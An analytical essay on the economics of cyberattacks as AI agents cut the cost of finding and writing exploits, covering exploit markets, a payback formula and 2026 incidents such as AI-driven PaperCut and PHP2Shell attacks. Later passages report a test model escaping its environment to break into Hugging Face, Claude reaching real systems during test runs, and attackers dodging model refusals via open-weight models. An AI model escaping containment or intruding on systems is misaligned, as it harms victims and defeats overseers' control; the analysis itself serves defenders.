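The evidence that attackers were slow to adopt new exploits is stronger. For roughly the first 800 days after an attack, a machine was more likely to receive another attack on the same flaw than an attack on a new one. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

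These figures probably make attackers look slower than they were. Some malware spreads by itself and keeps attacking machines long after its author has stopped making decisions. Symantec could also count only the attacks it recognised, and it would recognise an old exploit more readily than a new one. But 800 days is so far above the predicted minimum of 100 that the prediction would still hold after a large correction.

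The researchers then used regressions to find which factors were associated with the number of machines attacked. The table shows the results of their fullest model, which controls for the machine's region, its upgrade history and how often it was attacked.

| Property of the second attack | Coefficient | Effect on number of machines attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One more year since the first attack | −0.091 | 9% fewer |
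| Low-complexity flaw | −0.464 | 37% fewer |
| High-impact flaw (gives the attacker extensive control) | +0.236 | 27% more |
| Higher impact than the first flaw | −0.209 | 19% fewer |

All four effects have the signs Allodi and colleagues predicted. However, the model explains only 13% of the variation, and with 2.3 million rows almost any effect would be statistically significant. In the simplest version of the model, which has no controls, the effect of time has the wrong sign.

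The result for low-complexity flaws is hard to interpret because either outcome could have passed for evidence that attackers prefer easy flaws. Such a preference might lead them to attack more machines through those flaws, but the researchers predicted fewer, because a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to pay for itself. I would put more weight on a simpler count in their earlier working paper, where high-complexity flaws appeared in only about 1% of the pairs. Most second attacks used flaws of medium complexity, though, so attackers seem to have avoided the hardest flaws without always choosing the easiest.

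Work aversion is not the only possible explanation for why attackers used so few flaws, as the researchers acknowledge. Perhaps only a few people had the skill to write reliable exploits, and they were already working at full capacity. Or attackers may have had trouble finding suppliers and partners they could trust. What AI agents will change depends on which explanation is right. Agents could make up for a shortage of skill as well as reduce the labour cost of writing exploits, but easier exploit-writing wouldn't help someone who can't find a reliable partner to launder the money.

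### Six months between exploits

Sellers in the Russian criminal market that Allodi studied were also slow to bring out new exploits. He found 89 exploits on sale for 57 flaws, all in software from Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle. The median gap between new exploits for the same company's software was 175 days, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 401 days. Only two of the 57 flaws were of high complexity.

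Half of the exploits first went on sale more than 93 days after the flaw was published. The median age was 75 days for exploits sold on their own and 294 days for those in rented kits. The delay shrank by about 30% a year from 2010 to 2017, so the prediction of slow adoption was becoming less accurate well before anyone had an AI agent to write exploits. Any analysis of current timing data has to account for that trend.

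Symantec had seen mass attacks using 66 of the 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) gives rules of thumb based on regression results. The odds of mass attacks halve when the price of an exploit package doubles, and they double when the number of replies to the advertisement doubles. One would expect this if cost holds attackers back. But the estimates are shaky because they depend on how just 12 unused exploits differed from the rest. Popularity and low prices may also have a common cause, such as a seller with a good reputation and many customers.

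An exploit's price also differs from the cost of writing it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that production cost limits supply but doesn't set the market price by itself. In the market Allodi studied, renting a kit of about seven exploits for about three weeks cost around $700 on average. Packages sold outright averaged nearly $3,000 and usually held one exploit. The kit's owner could charge so little because many renters shared the development cost. The exploit's writer has to consider the machines that all the customers together can reach, while each customer only has to earn back the rent.

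### A payback test

The revenue terms in the model lead to a simpler test of whether a new exploit is worth its cost. The machines it newly brings within reach earn r × N × Δθ a year at first. Patching and discounting then shrink the value of that income at a combined rate of λ + δ. Adding up the whole shrinking stream gives the most an attacker should pay:

develop the exploit if C < rNΔθ / (λ + δ)

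In an invented example, a machine earns $5 a year, the patching rate is 1.5 and the discount rate is 0.2. At that patching rate, half of the owners patch within about five and a half months.

*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that an exploit took a median of 22 days to develop. If those are eight-hour days at $62 an hour, the engineer's wage used for the automated spear-phishing tool, an exploit costs about $10,900. The last column uses $100 as an example of a very cheap exploit. The actual cost of using agents would need to be measured.

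| Machines (N) | Newly reachable share (Δθ) | Most the attacker should pay | At $10,900 | At $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2% | About $59,000 | Pays | Pays |
| 10,000 | 2% | About $590 | Loses | Pays |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | $0 | Loses | Loses |

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* points out that when there are fewer machines to attack, the ceiling falls in proportion, but the cost of an exploit falls much less. With these figures, a $10,900 exploit has to compromise about 3,700 new machines to pay for itself, while a $100 exploit needs 34.

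The other inputs matter just as much. If each machine earned $500 a year, perhaps because it belonged to a company that would pay a ransom, the ceiling for 10,000 machines would be $59,000 again. Faster patching lowers the ceiling. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which owners could take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. If they took exactly six months, the patching rate would be about 4.6, and the ceiling in the first row would drop to about $21,000.

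Good measurements of these inputs are scarce. Development cost is also central to *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), a game-theoretic study of how attackers respond to defenders' patching rules, but the study's cost figures are synthetic too.

The payback test also reveals a mistake in the switching formula. The proof is in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, the earlier working paper by the same three researchers. Between two lines, the proof drops a δ that should multiply C. With the δ restored, it leads exactly to the payback test. The printed formula sets the ceiling too low by a factor of δ, which makes it a fifth of the right amount in this example. If an exploit costs $20,000 in the first row's situation, an attacker following the printed formula would wait 37 years, while one using the payback test would write it now. The correction doesn't change the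 directions of the effects, but the formula shouldn't be used to calculate dates.

The correction also changes the explanation for the delay. An attacker has a reason to wait only if something changes over time. Otherwise, the attacker should develop the exploit at once or never. The cost may fall, for example, as it did in the Russian market, where exploits generally became cheaper with age. Or owners may patch the flaw that the old exploit uses, so that a new exploit would let the attacker regain access to more machines.

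### When a second exploit costs almost nothing

Traditional security models assume an all-powerful attacker who uses every flaw. Allodi and colleagues describe this attacker as the limiting case of their model, in which the cost of an exploit falls to zero relative to revenue. Cheap AI-written exploits move real attackers towards that limit, which weakens the prediction of long delays. An attacker who can get an exploit for $100 has little reason to delay if it gives access to a few dozen new machines.

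The prediction of one exploit per version holds up better as costs fall. If the attacker can already reach every machine that has the second flaw, a second exploit is worth nothing, however little it costs to write. Allodi and colleagues say only that an attacker with free exploits could deploy one at any time, which means that the attacker is indifferent to adding a useless one.

Even a free exploit needs some upkeep, such as disguising it from antivirus software. The model omits upkeep because it costs very little compared with development. When development costs only a few dollars, upkeep may no longer be negligible, and it would then discourage attackers from collecting exploits that add nothing.

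A second exploit for the same program can become useful when the first stops working, but not if one update fixes both flaws. Suppose 20,000 machines run the same version of a program, and each update fixes every flaw known at the time. If two flaws become public together, the same update fixes both. Any machine still open to the second exploit is then also open to the first, so the second is never worth its cost, however low. This may partly explain why attackers use so few of the flaws in Microsoft's monthly batches, although each batch covers many products.

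An exploit for a second flaw can pay if that flaw becomes public later than the first. By then some owners will have installed the first update, and the new exploit will work on their machines where the old one no longer does. With the figures from the payback test, a $10,900 exploit for the second flaw pays if the two disclosures are at least 50 days apart, and a $100 exploit pays if they are at least ten hours apart. Attackers with cheap exploits could follow a popular program from one flaw to the next and regain access to machines each time their owners patched, but they would still have little use for several exploits at once.

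A similar thing happens when defenders block an exploit without patching the flaw. Allodi and colleagues suggest that filtering out the one exploit in circulation may be better than installing a disruptive update, since mass attackers will leave the other flaws in that version alone. That advice depends on exploits being expensive. Once a filter blocks the existing exploit, an attacker who can get one for another flaw for $100 needs to reach only 34 of the filtered machines to make a profit.

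Competition between attackers also weakens the prediction. A newcomer without the first exploit can't reach any of the 20,000 machines, so an exploit for either flaw would open all of them. When exploits were expensive, newcomers normally rented the existing one, which kept the number of exploited flaws low. If writing an exploit is cheap, they can instead write a private one for whichever flaw is easiest.

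However, if the newcomer exploits a different flaw in the same version, he still competes for the same machines. If ten attackers share the 20,000 machines and each victim can pay only once, each attacker's revenue falls to 50 cents per machine, and the most he should pay for an exploit falls from $59,000 to $5,900. An exploit for a program nobody else is attacking would earn the full amount on each machine. Competition should therefore push attackers towards other software more than towards further flaws in software that is already under attack. An exception would be when the first intruder closes the flaw to keep rivals out, because they would then need a different flaw to get in.

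The working paper by Allodi and colleagues describes traditional models in which each attacker looks for a flaw that nobody else is making money from, so with enough attackers, every flaw is exploited. The researchers reject this conclusion because development costs keep attackers crowded around existing exploits. If those costs nearly disappear, the traditional argument becomes much more plausible for programs that have no exploit yet.

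Symantec's data contain one example of a nearly free second exploit, the pair of flaws that broke the predicted order for Internet Explorer. Both flaws were in version 7 and became public 98 days apart. The published exploit code for one was essentially the code for the other, rearranged and with the variables renamed. Attackers used both. Allodi and colleagues count this as support for their model, because the cost of the second exploit was close to zero. But attackers may also have had other reasons to use it. At the patching rate in the example, about a third of owners would have fixed the first flaw within 98 days. Both exploits were also unreliable, so the second may have worked on machines where the first had failed. A single case can't show which of these reasons mattered.

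## Which attack costs AI agents lower, and by how much

The $100 exploit price in the payback test was hypothetical. Real prices are scarce because criminals rarely disclose what they spend, and most researchers report what an agent achieved but not what it cost. The available figures suggest that agents have made some steps of an attack far cheaper and left the cost of others almost unchanged.

### Scanning was already nearly free

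Attackers could already find exposed systems without AI. ZMap, a free scanner that Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman released in 2013, can check nearly every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, for one type of service. This takes about 45 minutes on a single computer with a fast connection. Attackers can also look systems up in Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

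Agents can't improve much on that price. Spending one cent of computing on each of the about 3.7 billion public addresses would cost $37 million. It is cheaper to use an ordinary scanner to list systems and send agents only to those. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that between late August and early October 2026, Google saw an attacker use a customised version of PentAGI, an open-source agent framework for security testing, to look for vulnerabilities in a wide range of organisations in Asia. Google also noted that such frameworks are easier to detect when they run without restrictions, because they leave a conspicuous trail.

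### Finding a flaw

Flaws have become easier to find. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, an open-source program for copying files to and from cloud storage, said in August 2026 that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month, which is about 240 times the old monthly rate. He also estimated that about 75% of the reports contain something worth looking at (quoted in Willison, 2026). But more people may be looking for flaws now that it takes less skill, so the cost of finding each one has not necessarily fallen 240-fold.

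Discovery can still be expensive when the target is hard. In July 2026 Anthropic published mathematical weaknesses that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the encryption standard AES. The work took the model 60 hours and cost an estimated $100,000. Neither weakness has a practical effect on today's systems. Mass attackers don't need such original findings, because they can look for common mistakes in ordinary software or start from hints from other people.

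In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described what happened after OCaml developers shared a security fix for discussion. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving probes for the same kind of flaw. He would normally have expected to have a few days. He then gave his own agents only a rough idea of the flaw, and they found it. He concluded that he could have been exploiting it "well before the public patch was available" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

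Madhavapeddy's experiment with his own agents is stronger evidence than the probes. Many websites receive such probes every day, so these may be a coincidence, and a probe doesn't show that anyone broke in. The experiment shows that a rumour can be enough, although Madhavapeddy knows OCaml far better than most attackers and may have given his agents better directions than they would.

Other people with the same tools may find the same flaw. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argues that developers should treat any flaw found with a public model as already public, citing a case in which several groups using language models reported the same flaw while the first report was still secret. If such rediscovery is common, language models lower the value of a zero-day as well as its cost. An attacker who pays for one wants to be the only one who has it, and that is less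 likely when others can find it with a few hours of computing.

The zero-day exploit of May 2026, which Google believes an attacker developed with AI, bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check that many services make after a password. The model seems to have found a hidden assumption in the login process about what the software could trust, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). Conventional security tools often miss such subtle weaknesses, so finding one would usually have taken an expert who could read the code and work out what its developers had assumed.

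John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks there are probably many more such exploits that nobody has traced to AI. He may well be right, since an exploit may contain no sign that AI helped write it. But the case doesn't show how much the exploit cost to develop, because the attacker may have succeeded at the first attempt or after thousands of failures.

### Writing the exploit

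In the RAND study, an exploit took a median of 22 days to develop, or about $10,900 at an engineer's wage. In a March 2026 essay quoted by Willison, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek predicted that agents would drastically change the economics of exploit development within months. By September, a team at the security firm Calif, working with AI, had found a flaw in the messaging app WeChat and written the first working exploit in about two days. The team needed one more week to build a worm that spreads from phone to phone through WeChat calls. Calif says a worm like this used to take a larger team months.

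Two days of work is far less than 22, but it still costs far more than $100. If four people (a guess at the team's size) worked on the flaw for two eight-hour days at $62 an hour, their labour cost about $4,000 before any charges for the models. Calif's staff also decided what to target and how to test it safely. Security firms like to publicise their fastest work, so the typical saving is probably smaller.

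Models working alone still fail at most hard exploits. Anthropic drew 100 tasks at random from an internal benchmark that requires the model to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, succeeded in 4% of its attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, never succeeded. The average cost of a working exploit is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, so for an exploit to cost $100 on average, each attempt could cost at most $4 with GLM-5.3 or $6 with Mythos Preview.

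This calculation treats all flaws as equally hard to exploit. If a few are easy and the rest are beyond the model's ability, repeated attempts on a hard one waste money. An attacker can avoid this by trying many flaws and keeping whichever exploits work. Mass attackers can therefore accept a 4% success rate much more easily than a spy who needs to get into one particular program.

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described exploit_agent, an attacker's system that Google's researchers found on an exposed server. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When the comparison points to a likely flaw, a language model drafts an exploit and the system runs it, with no human in between. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets.

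The operator of such a system pays once to build it. After that, each new patch is a chance to produce another exploit for little more than the cost of computing, and the model has only limited material to examine. Even so, the operator chose popular applications, where each exploit reaches more machines.

Riley reports that the same server held data from victims, and that the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The data is evidence that some break-ins succeeded, but it doesn't show how many used the AI-written exploits. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so some victims may have lost their data without any exploit. Other scripts removed rival attackers' webshells, which are small programs for controlling a hacked web server, so at least some of the websites were vulnerable enough that other attackers had already broken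 in.

Security researchers can work just as fast. When two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software became public, researchers, including some at the security company Huntress, used language models to write working exploits within a day.

### Two days to an exploit, two months to a patch

PHP2Shell is a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the first on 19 August 2026 using two commercial AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. By 21 August they had confirmed that an attacker could take over websites built with Drupal and WordPress, two popular content management systems. Wiz reported its findings on 24 August, PHP's developers acknowledged them four weeks later, and the corrected versions came out on 21 October, two months after the researchers had confirmed the attack.

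Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before their disclosure, according to Poireault (2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). Arghire (2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October and mass activity began shortly after the patches. He adds that many servers run outdated PHP.

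A well-known leak explains some of the later attacks but not the first, on 17 October. The flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online on 20 October, without technical details. That evening Calif, which had also reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The PHP Foundation believes the video helped others develop exploits faster. Whoever made the first attack must have found the flaws independently or heard about them earlier. Either could have happened without AI, so PHP2Shell is better evidence of how quickly Wiz could work than of what the attack cost.

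*PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that attempts soon reached the millions, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives a much calmer impression. The reports may be based on different counts. An automated attempt costs almost nothing to send, and millions of them can fail. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes a much smaller campaign with a known outcome, in which China-linked hackers attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and broke into a network linked to the US government.

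### Working inside an unfamiliar system

After attackers choose a target, they still have to adapt to it. The most detailed prices for this work come from practice websites. *Mako* describes an agent that broke into all 104 websites in a public test suite for $478.99 in model charges, or about $4.61 each. The designers planted a realistic flaw in each website, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a random code, starting with only the web address.

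The total probably includes many failed attempts. Mako used about 1.03 billion tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for, but its successful runs took an average of only 10.5 turns. If those runs had used all the tokens, each turn would have taken almost a million, which is about the most that Mako's main model can process at once. The agent is unlikely to have reached that limit on nearly every turn, so much of the money must have gone on work not included in the turn count.

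Hard cases accounted for a disproportionate share of the cost. Mako starts with a cheap model and switches to a more expensive one if it has found nothing after 70% of its permitted turns. The expensive model processed about 8% of the tokens but accounted for 36% of the cost. Many real websites have no flaw Mako could exploit, so it would switch to the expensive model much more often.

The $4.61 also leaves out staff time. The project added or substantially improved about 50 of Mako's tools during the tests, and Mako wrote some of them itself. If people had spent one working day on each tool at $62 an hour, that would have added about $24,800, or nearly $240 per website. Tools like these are a fixed cost, and they make a big difference. Mako solved the eight hardest websites in a median of two turns because it already had a suitable tool for them.

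Human testers have attempted the same suite, and one with 20 years of experience solved about 85% of the websites in 40 hours. At $62 an hour, a low rate for someone so senior, the work would cost $2,480, or about $28 per solved website, six times Mako's price.

The gap might disappear for a criminal employer. The Conti manager budgeted $23,347 a month for 16 reverse engineers, or about $1,460 each. Forty hours is about a quarter of a month's work, so at that wage the experienced tester would cost $365, or $4.13 per solved website, slightly less than Mako cost. Conti probably couldn't have hired anyone that good for so little. But some attackers had access to cheap skilled labour before AI, and for them the main advantage of agents may be the number they can start at once, since no criminal group could have hired a thousand testers for a single afternoon.

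After a break-in, an attacker has to find out what the machine contains and decide what to do with it. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that leaves both tasks to a language model. The model surveys the victim's machine, picks out sensitive files, writes the code to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and composes a ransom note that mentions what it found. A complete run costs roughly $0.70. Raz and colleagues assume that the attacker is already on the machine and leave out negotiation and payment, so this price covers only part of an attack.

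In July 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing with its safeguards turned off escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion lasted five days. Hugging Face's staff concluded that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, but that the agent tested more routes and replaced failed ones faster. OpenAI paid for the computing and may have set a very generous limit, so although the intrusion is evidence of what an agent can do, it doesn't show that an agent can do it cheaply.

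Some targets can be breached without an exploit, so the cost of writing exploits doesn't protect them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached real systems. Claude had broken into the affected organisations with basic techniques, such as taking advantage of weak passwords.

The figures below come from different targets, so the two cost columns are only roughly comparable.

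| Step | Before AI agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the internet | About 45 minutes on one computer | About the same |
| Finding a flaw | Expert time, with no standard price | Varies from a short run with a good hint to $100,000 for new mathematics |
| Writing an exploit | A median of 22 days, or about $10,900 | About two days for Calif's team, including finding the flaw |
| Breaking into a practice website | About $28 of an experienced tester's time | $4.61 in model charges |
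| Choosing files and writing a ransom note | An operator's time | Part of a run costing roughly $0.70 |

### From a practice website to a paying victim

Solving a benchmark task costs much less than getting a victim to pay. Suppose an agent spends $4.61 on each real website it tries and breaks into one in 50. Each break-in then costs about $230. If one in 20 of those victims pays, each paying victim costs about $4,600 in model charges alone, a thousand times the cost of a single attempt. Both rates are invented for illustration.

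The true figure would probably be higher, because failures tend to cost more than successes. An agent can stop when it finds a flaw, but otherwise it continues until its budget runs out. Mako's median successful run took seven turns, and its usual limit in the tests was 25. *Mako* therefore offers little guidance on what a day spent on websites that turn out to be secure would cost.

A working exploit is a fixed cost, so the cost per victim falls as the exploit is used on more machines. If an exploit costs $4,000 and works on 1,000 machines, and one in 20 of their owners pays, it costs $80 per paying victim. The exploit can therefore be the better purchase even though it costs almost 900 times as much as solving one practice website. Agents that start afresh at every target make most sense where no single exploit would work on enough targets to justify its cost.

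*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that agents need only a low success rate to be profitable, since they can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost. That is true if each attempt costs a fraction of a cent, as it does with a scanner, but at several dollars per attempt, a low success rate soon becomes expensive. These prices exclude servers, lists of targets, the work of turning access into money, and the exploits that worked in a test but failed on customers' machines.

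### Who pays for the computing

Mako was cheap partly because its main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was cheap and about a year old. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those prices, Mako's tokens would have cost about $5,300, or $51 per website, which is more than the experienced tester would have cost at $62 an hour. The actual cost would be lower, because a stronger model might need fewer attempts and OpenAI discounts text the model has recently read by 90%.

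Companies that sell access to models can also refuse requests or close accounts. Raz and colleagues avoided both problems by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Madhavapeddy similarly switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro when Claude Fable refused to look for the OCaml flaw. The operator of exploit_agent had connected it to both commercial and locally hosted models. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* points out that an attacker who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals with a little extra training.

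The main drawback of avoiding refusals is therefore a less capable model. In Anthropic's test, the open-weight GLM-5.3 succeeded two-thirds as often as Mythos Preview, so it would need one and a half times as many attempts per exploit. If each model tried each task only once, GLM-5.3 had four successes and Mythos Preview had six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Running an open-weight model on a rented machine also makes computing a fixed cost, because the rent is the same whether the agents are busy or idle. At an invented rent of $480 a day, an attacker making 10,000 attempts a day pays about five cents for each. At 50 attempts a day, each costs $9.60, and paying a provider by the token might be cheaper. Open-weight models save the most money for attackers who have enough targets to keep the hardware busy.

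Attackers can use stolen accounts to make someone else pay for their computing. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a financially motivated attacker who took over an organisation's cloud infrastructure and ran a group of agents on it, in a mass exploitation campaign that lasted only six hours. The attacker still had to get into the infrastructure first. Attackers who use other people's computing also have good reason to hurry, because the owner can end the campaign as soon as they notice it.

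Suppose a stolen account costs $50 and provides $1,000 worth of computing before its owner shuts it down. The attacker then pays 5% of the normal price, so an attempt that would have cost 50 cents costs 2.5 cents. With a gain of $200 per viable target, as in the density test, the attack breaks even when one target in 8,000 is viable, compared with one in 400 at full price.

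## Rarely used software and low-value victims

An attacker who breaks even when one target in 8,000 is viable can afford to try software and victims that were previously not worth attackers' time. This long tail includes both the many programs with few users and the many victims of low value. Attackers ignored these two groups for different reasons.

A browser extension with 800 users was safe because an exploit for it would take days to write and would work against only those 800 people. This protected any rich users it had as much as the others. A village library whose website runs on WordPress uses the same software as millions of other sites, so somebody may already have written an exploit and made enough money from other sites to justify the work. If anything protected the library, it was that breaking in and finding something to sell took more work than the likely proceeds would justify.

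A break-in at the library is evidence that attacking each extra victim now takes little work, but not that attackers will write exploits for obscure extensions. The library would have no new reason to worry if someone attacked the extension, although that attack would be evidence that writing exploits now takes little work.

### What a program with 10,000 users is worth

In May 2025, Nicholas Carlini and seven co-authors set out the case for expecting attacks on rare software in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They start from a deliberately simple formula:

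value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

"Profit per exploit" means what the attacker makes from each affected user, minus the cost of turning access into money. The formula resembles the payback test but leaves out patching and discounting.

Suppose an attacker makes $0.50 per user from a program with 10,000 users, or $5,000 in total. The attacker loses $15,000 if finding a flaw and writing the exploit costs $20,000, but makes $4,500 if it costs $500. The attacker breaks even at 40,000 users in the first case and 1,000 in the second. These numbers are invented, but the researchers reason similarly when they write that even a cost of $1,000 would require several thousand users.

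Honest researchers had little reason to look at unpopular programs either. Large projects may pay tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a report of a serious flaw, while small ones often have nobody to receive one. Easily found flaws have therefore had years to accumulate in software that no expert has examined. For this reason, Carlini and his co-authors thought the models of 2025 could matter before they were as good as human experts. A model that can find only simple flaws is of little use against Windows, but it may succeed against a program nobody has checked.

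The researchers tested this on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of each one and reported possible flaws in 54. The researchers checked the reports by hand and confirmed 19. Three of the flaws were high-severity, and two of those would have let one user attack another. Running the model cost $270, which is $1.35 per extension or $90 per high-severity flaw.

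The researchers considered this too expensive to be a practical attack. For comparison, they cited an average reward of $501 for reporting a flaw of this type to companies with millions of users. But an attacker could earn more or less than the reward a company pays. At $0.50 per user, an extension with 1,000 users would be worth up to $500, well above the $90 it cost to find a serious flaw.

Checking the reports was probably the larger expense. The researchers had hoped that the model would also write working exploits, but it couldn't. Testing a flaw often meant, for example, opening an account on a social media site, which models refused to do or did slowly. If a person needed an hour to check each of the 54 reports, at the engineer's wage of $62, checking would have cost about $3,350. Each high-severity flaw would then have cost about $1,200, and the attack would have lost money. The paper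 argues that a model's mistakes matter little to attackers, since losing 10% of attempts only reduces the value by 10%. That holds once a machine does the checking, but in this experiment 65% of the reports were wrong and a person had to identify them.

Models have since become much better at this step. In July 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre warned large organisations in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* that attackers might use AI to develop exploits within hours. The exploit_agent system that Google described that November did so without a human, though its operator still chose popular web applications. When exploits take little labour to develop, attacking rarely used software can be worthwhile, but attackers still get a better return from popular software as long as it has flaws to exploit.

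Neglect makes rarely used software more attractive to attackers than its number of users suggests. When the researchers reported the flaws, one developer replied and released a fix, and the others never answered. Another extension took instructions from a web address whose registration had lapsed, so anyone who bought the address could have changed what the extension's users saw. In the payback test, a flaw that nobody patches is worth 8.5 times as much as one patched at the rate in the earlier example, if the attacker can keep earning from the same machines.

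### Making each victim worth more

Carlini and his co-authors also looked at the other half of their formula, the profit from each victim. Ordinary ransomware works the same way on every computer, and it fails against anyone who has a backup. A model could instead read everything on the computer to find what its owner would pay most to protect. Low-value victims might then be worth more than attackers had assumed.

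The researchers used the Enron emails, half a million messages to and from 150 employees of the bankrupt energy company. A conventional tool for finding sensitive data searched all of them for $1.50. It found slightly over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its finds were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct, but cost between $60 and $100. The researchers calculated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than $0.40.

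The model's advantage was larger in other languages. The researchers translated a sample of 1,000 documents into ten languages and repeated the search. In Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found 21 passwords, less than a tenth as many as in English, while the model's results changed by no more than 6%. People whose language attackers couldn't read had some protection, regardless of their wealth, and models largely remove it.

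In the most ambitious test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each employee's emails together and described everyone that person wrote to. It worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague from emails in which he discussed groceries with one woman and secret meetings with another. The table compares the cost of this search with the costs of others in the study. The figure for the web images is the researchers' estimate of one cent per image, multiplied by a million.

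| Material | Cost of the search | What the model found |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, for passwords | $60 to $100 | More than 600 passwords |
| Enron emails, for compromising facts | Several thousand dollars | An extramarital affair |
| 680 Enron audio recordings | Up to $15 | Three discussions that clearly incriminated the company |
| One million images from the web | About $10,000 | 12 images with real financial information |

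The web images cost more than $800 per useful find because almost none of them contained anything valuable, which is the density problem again, this time within the victim's data. The affair was expensive to find for the same reason. A $3,000 search would cost only $20 per employee, but the blackmailer would have to recover the full $3,000 from one man.

Models could also use the access they gained. In a simulated attack on a bank's website, Claude 3.7 Sonnet navigated the menus and entered a $500 transfer, for about $3 in computing. The real bank would have stopped the transfer by asking the customer to confirm the new recipient through a second channel. In another test, the model altered five differently built web servers so that they passed on users' passwords. The same instructions worked for all five, although each server would normally have needed its own custom code. The server test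 is better evidence of low-cost adaptation than the Enron test, because the Enron emails had been public for over 20 years and Claude may have seen discussions of them in training.

Prices have fallen since then. The researchers had already found that GPT-4o mini was better at spotting passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much. Later in 2025, the ransomware prototype that Raz and colleagues built cost about $0.70 a run, though it had far less to read than half a million emails.

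Nobody has shown how much extra money attackers would make by searching victims' files for secrets. A secret is worth something to a blackmailer only if its owner has money and believes that paying will keep it quiet. Personal extortion should therefore add most to the value of targeting fairly wealthy people with good backups, who don't need to pay to recover their files. It should add very little to the value of targeting a village library, which has few secrets and little money.

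### Two days of attacks on PaperCut

PaperCut began to uncover the two flaws in its print-management software on the morning of 27 August 2026, when an education customer reported an apparent break-in to its PaperCut server. According to PaperCut's *Behind the scenes* (2026), a post by the company's chief executive, staff first suspected an old flaw but realised by midday that it was probably a zero-day. A second customer reported a similar attack that afternoon. PaperCut told customers to take their servers off the public internet and released an emergency patch at 2:10 the next morning, Australian time.

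The attacker behind the best-documented campaign started on 31 August, four days after the first report. GreyNoise, a company that records attacks on decoy machines, describes the attacker as probably Russian-speaking but doesn't know whether this was one person or several. The attacker created an empty workspace and downloaded PaperCut's advisory and copies of the software from before and after the patch. AI agents using a DeepSeek model and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then compared the two versions, developed exploits, tested them on a practice network and drew up lists of targets. The agents broke into an organisation's server in Australia just under four hours after the attacker started, and had full control of its network a little over two hours later.

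The main campaign began the next morning, with hundreds of agents. They broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. The last break-in GreyNoise recorded was on the afternoon of 2 September, 49 hours after the attacker created the workspace. By then the agents had broken into at least 440 servers in 48 countries. GreyNoise could name 395 of the organisations that owned them. Educational organisations owned 204 of the servers, charities and religious organisations owned 21, and libraries and archives owned 13.

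The agents often got no further than breaking into a server. The table shows the number of servers on which they reached each later stage. "Secrets" are credentials stored by the operating system or the organisation's network, which can give access to other machines. "Full control" means administrator rights over the whole Windows network.

| Stage reached | All servers | Share of all | Education servers | Share of education |
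|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken into | 440 | 100% | 204 | 100% |
| Login details harvested | 280 | 64% | 129 | 63% |
| System or network secrets taken | 147 | 33% | 67 | 33% |
| Full control | 12 | 3% | 7 | 3% |

Some of the drop is due to victims the attacker had not followed up on. When the agents did gain full control, they took between five and 144 minutes.

GreyNoise thinks the number of schools among the victims more likely reflects who buys PaperCut than an attacker seeking out weak and poor victims. The shares in the table support this, since the agents got about as far in education as in other sectors. The attacker did sort his targets, but mostly by whether an attack would work. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which is based on files from the attacker's own exposed server, describes quick checks to see whether a machine was reachable and ran PaperCut before the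 agents put more effort into it. The attacker also had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but the agents broke into 20 servers in eight of them.

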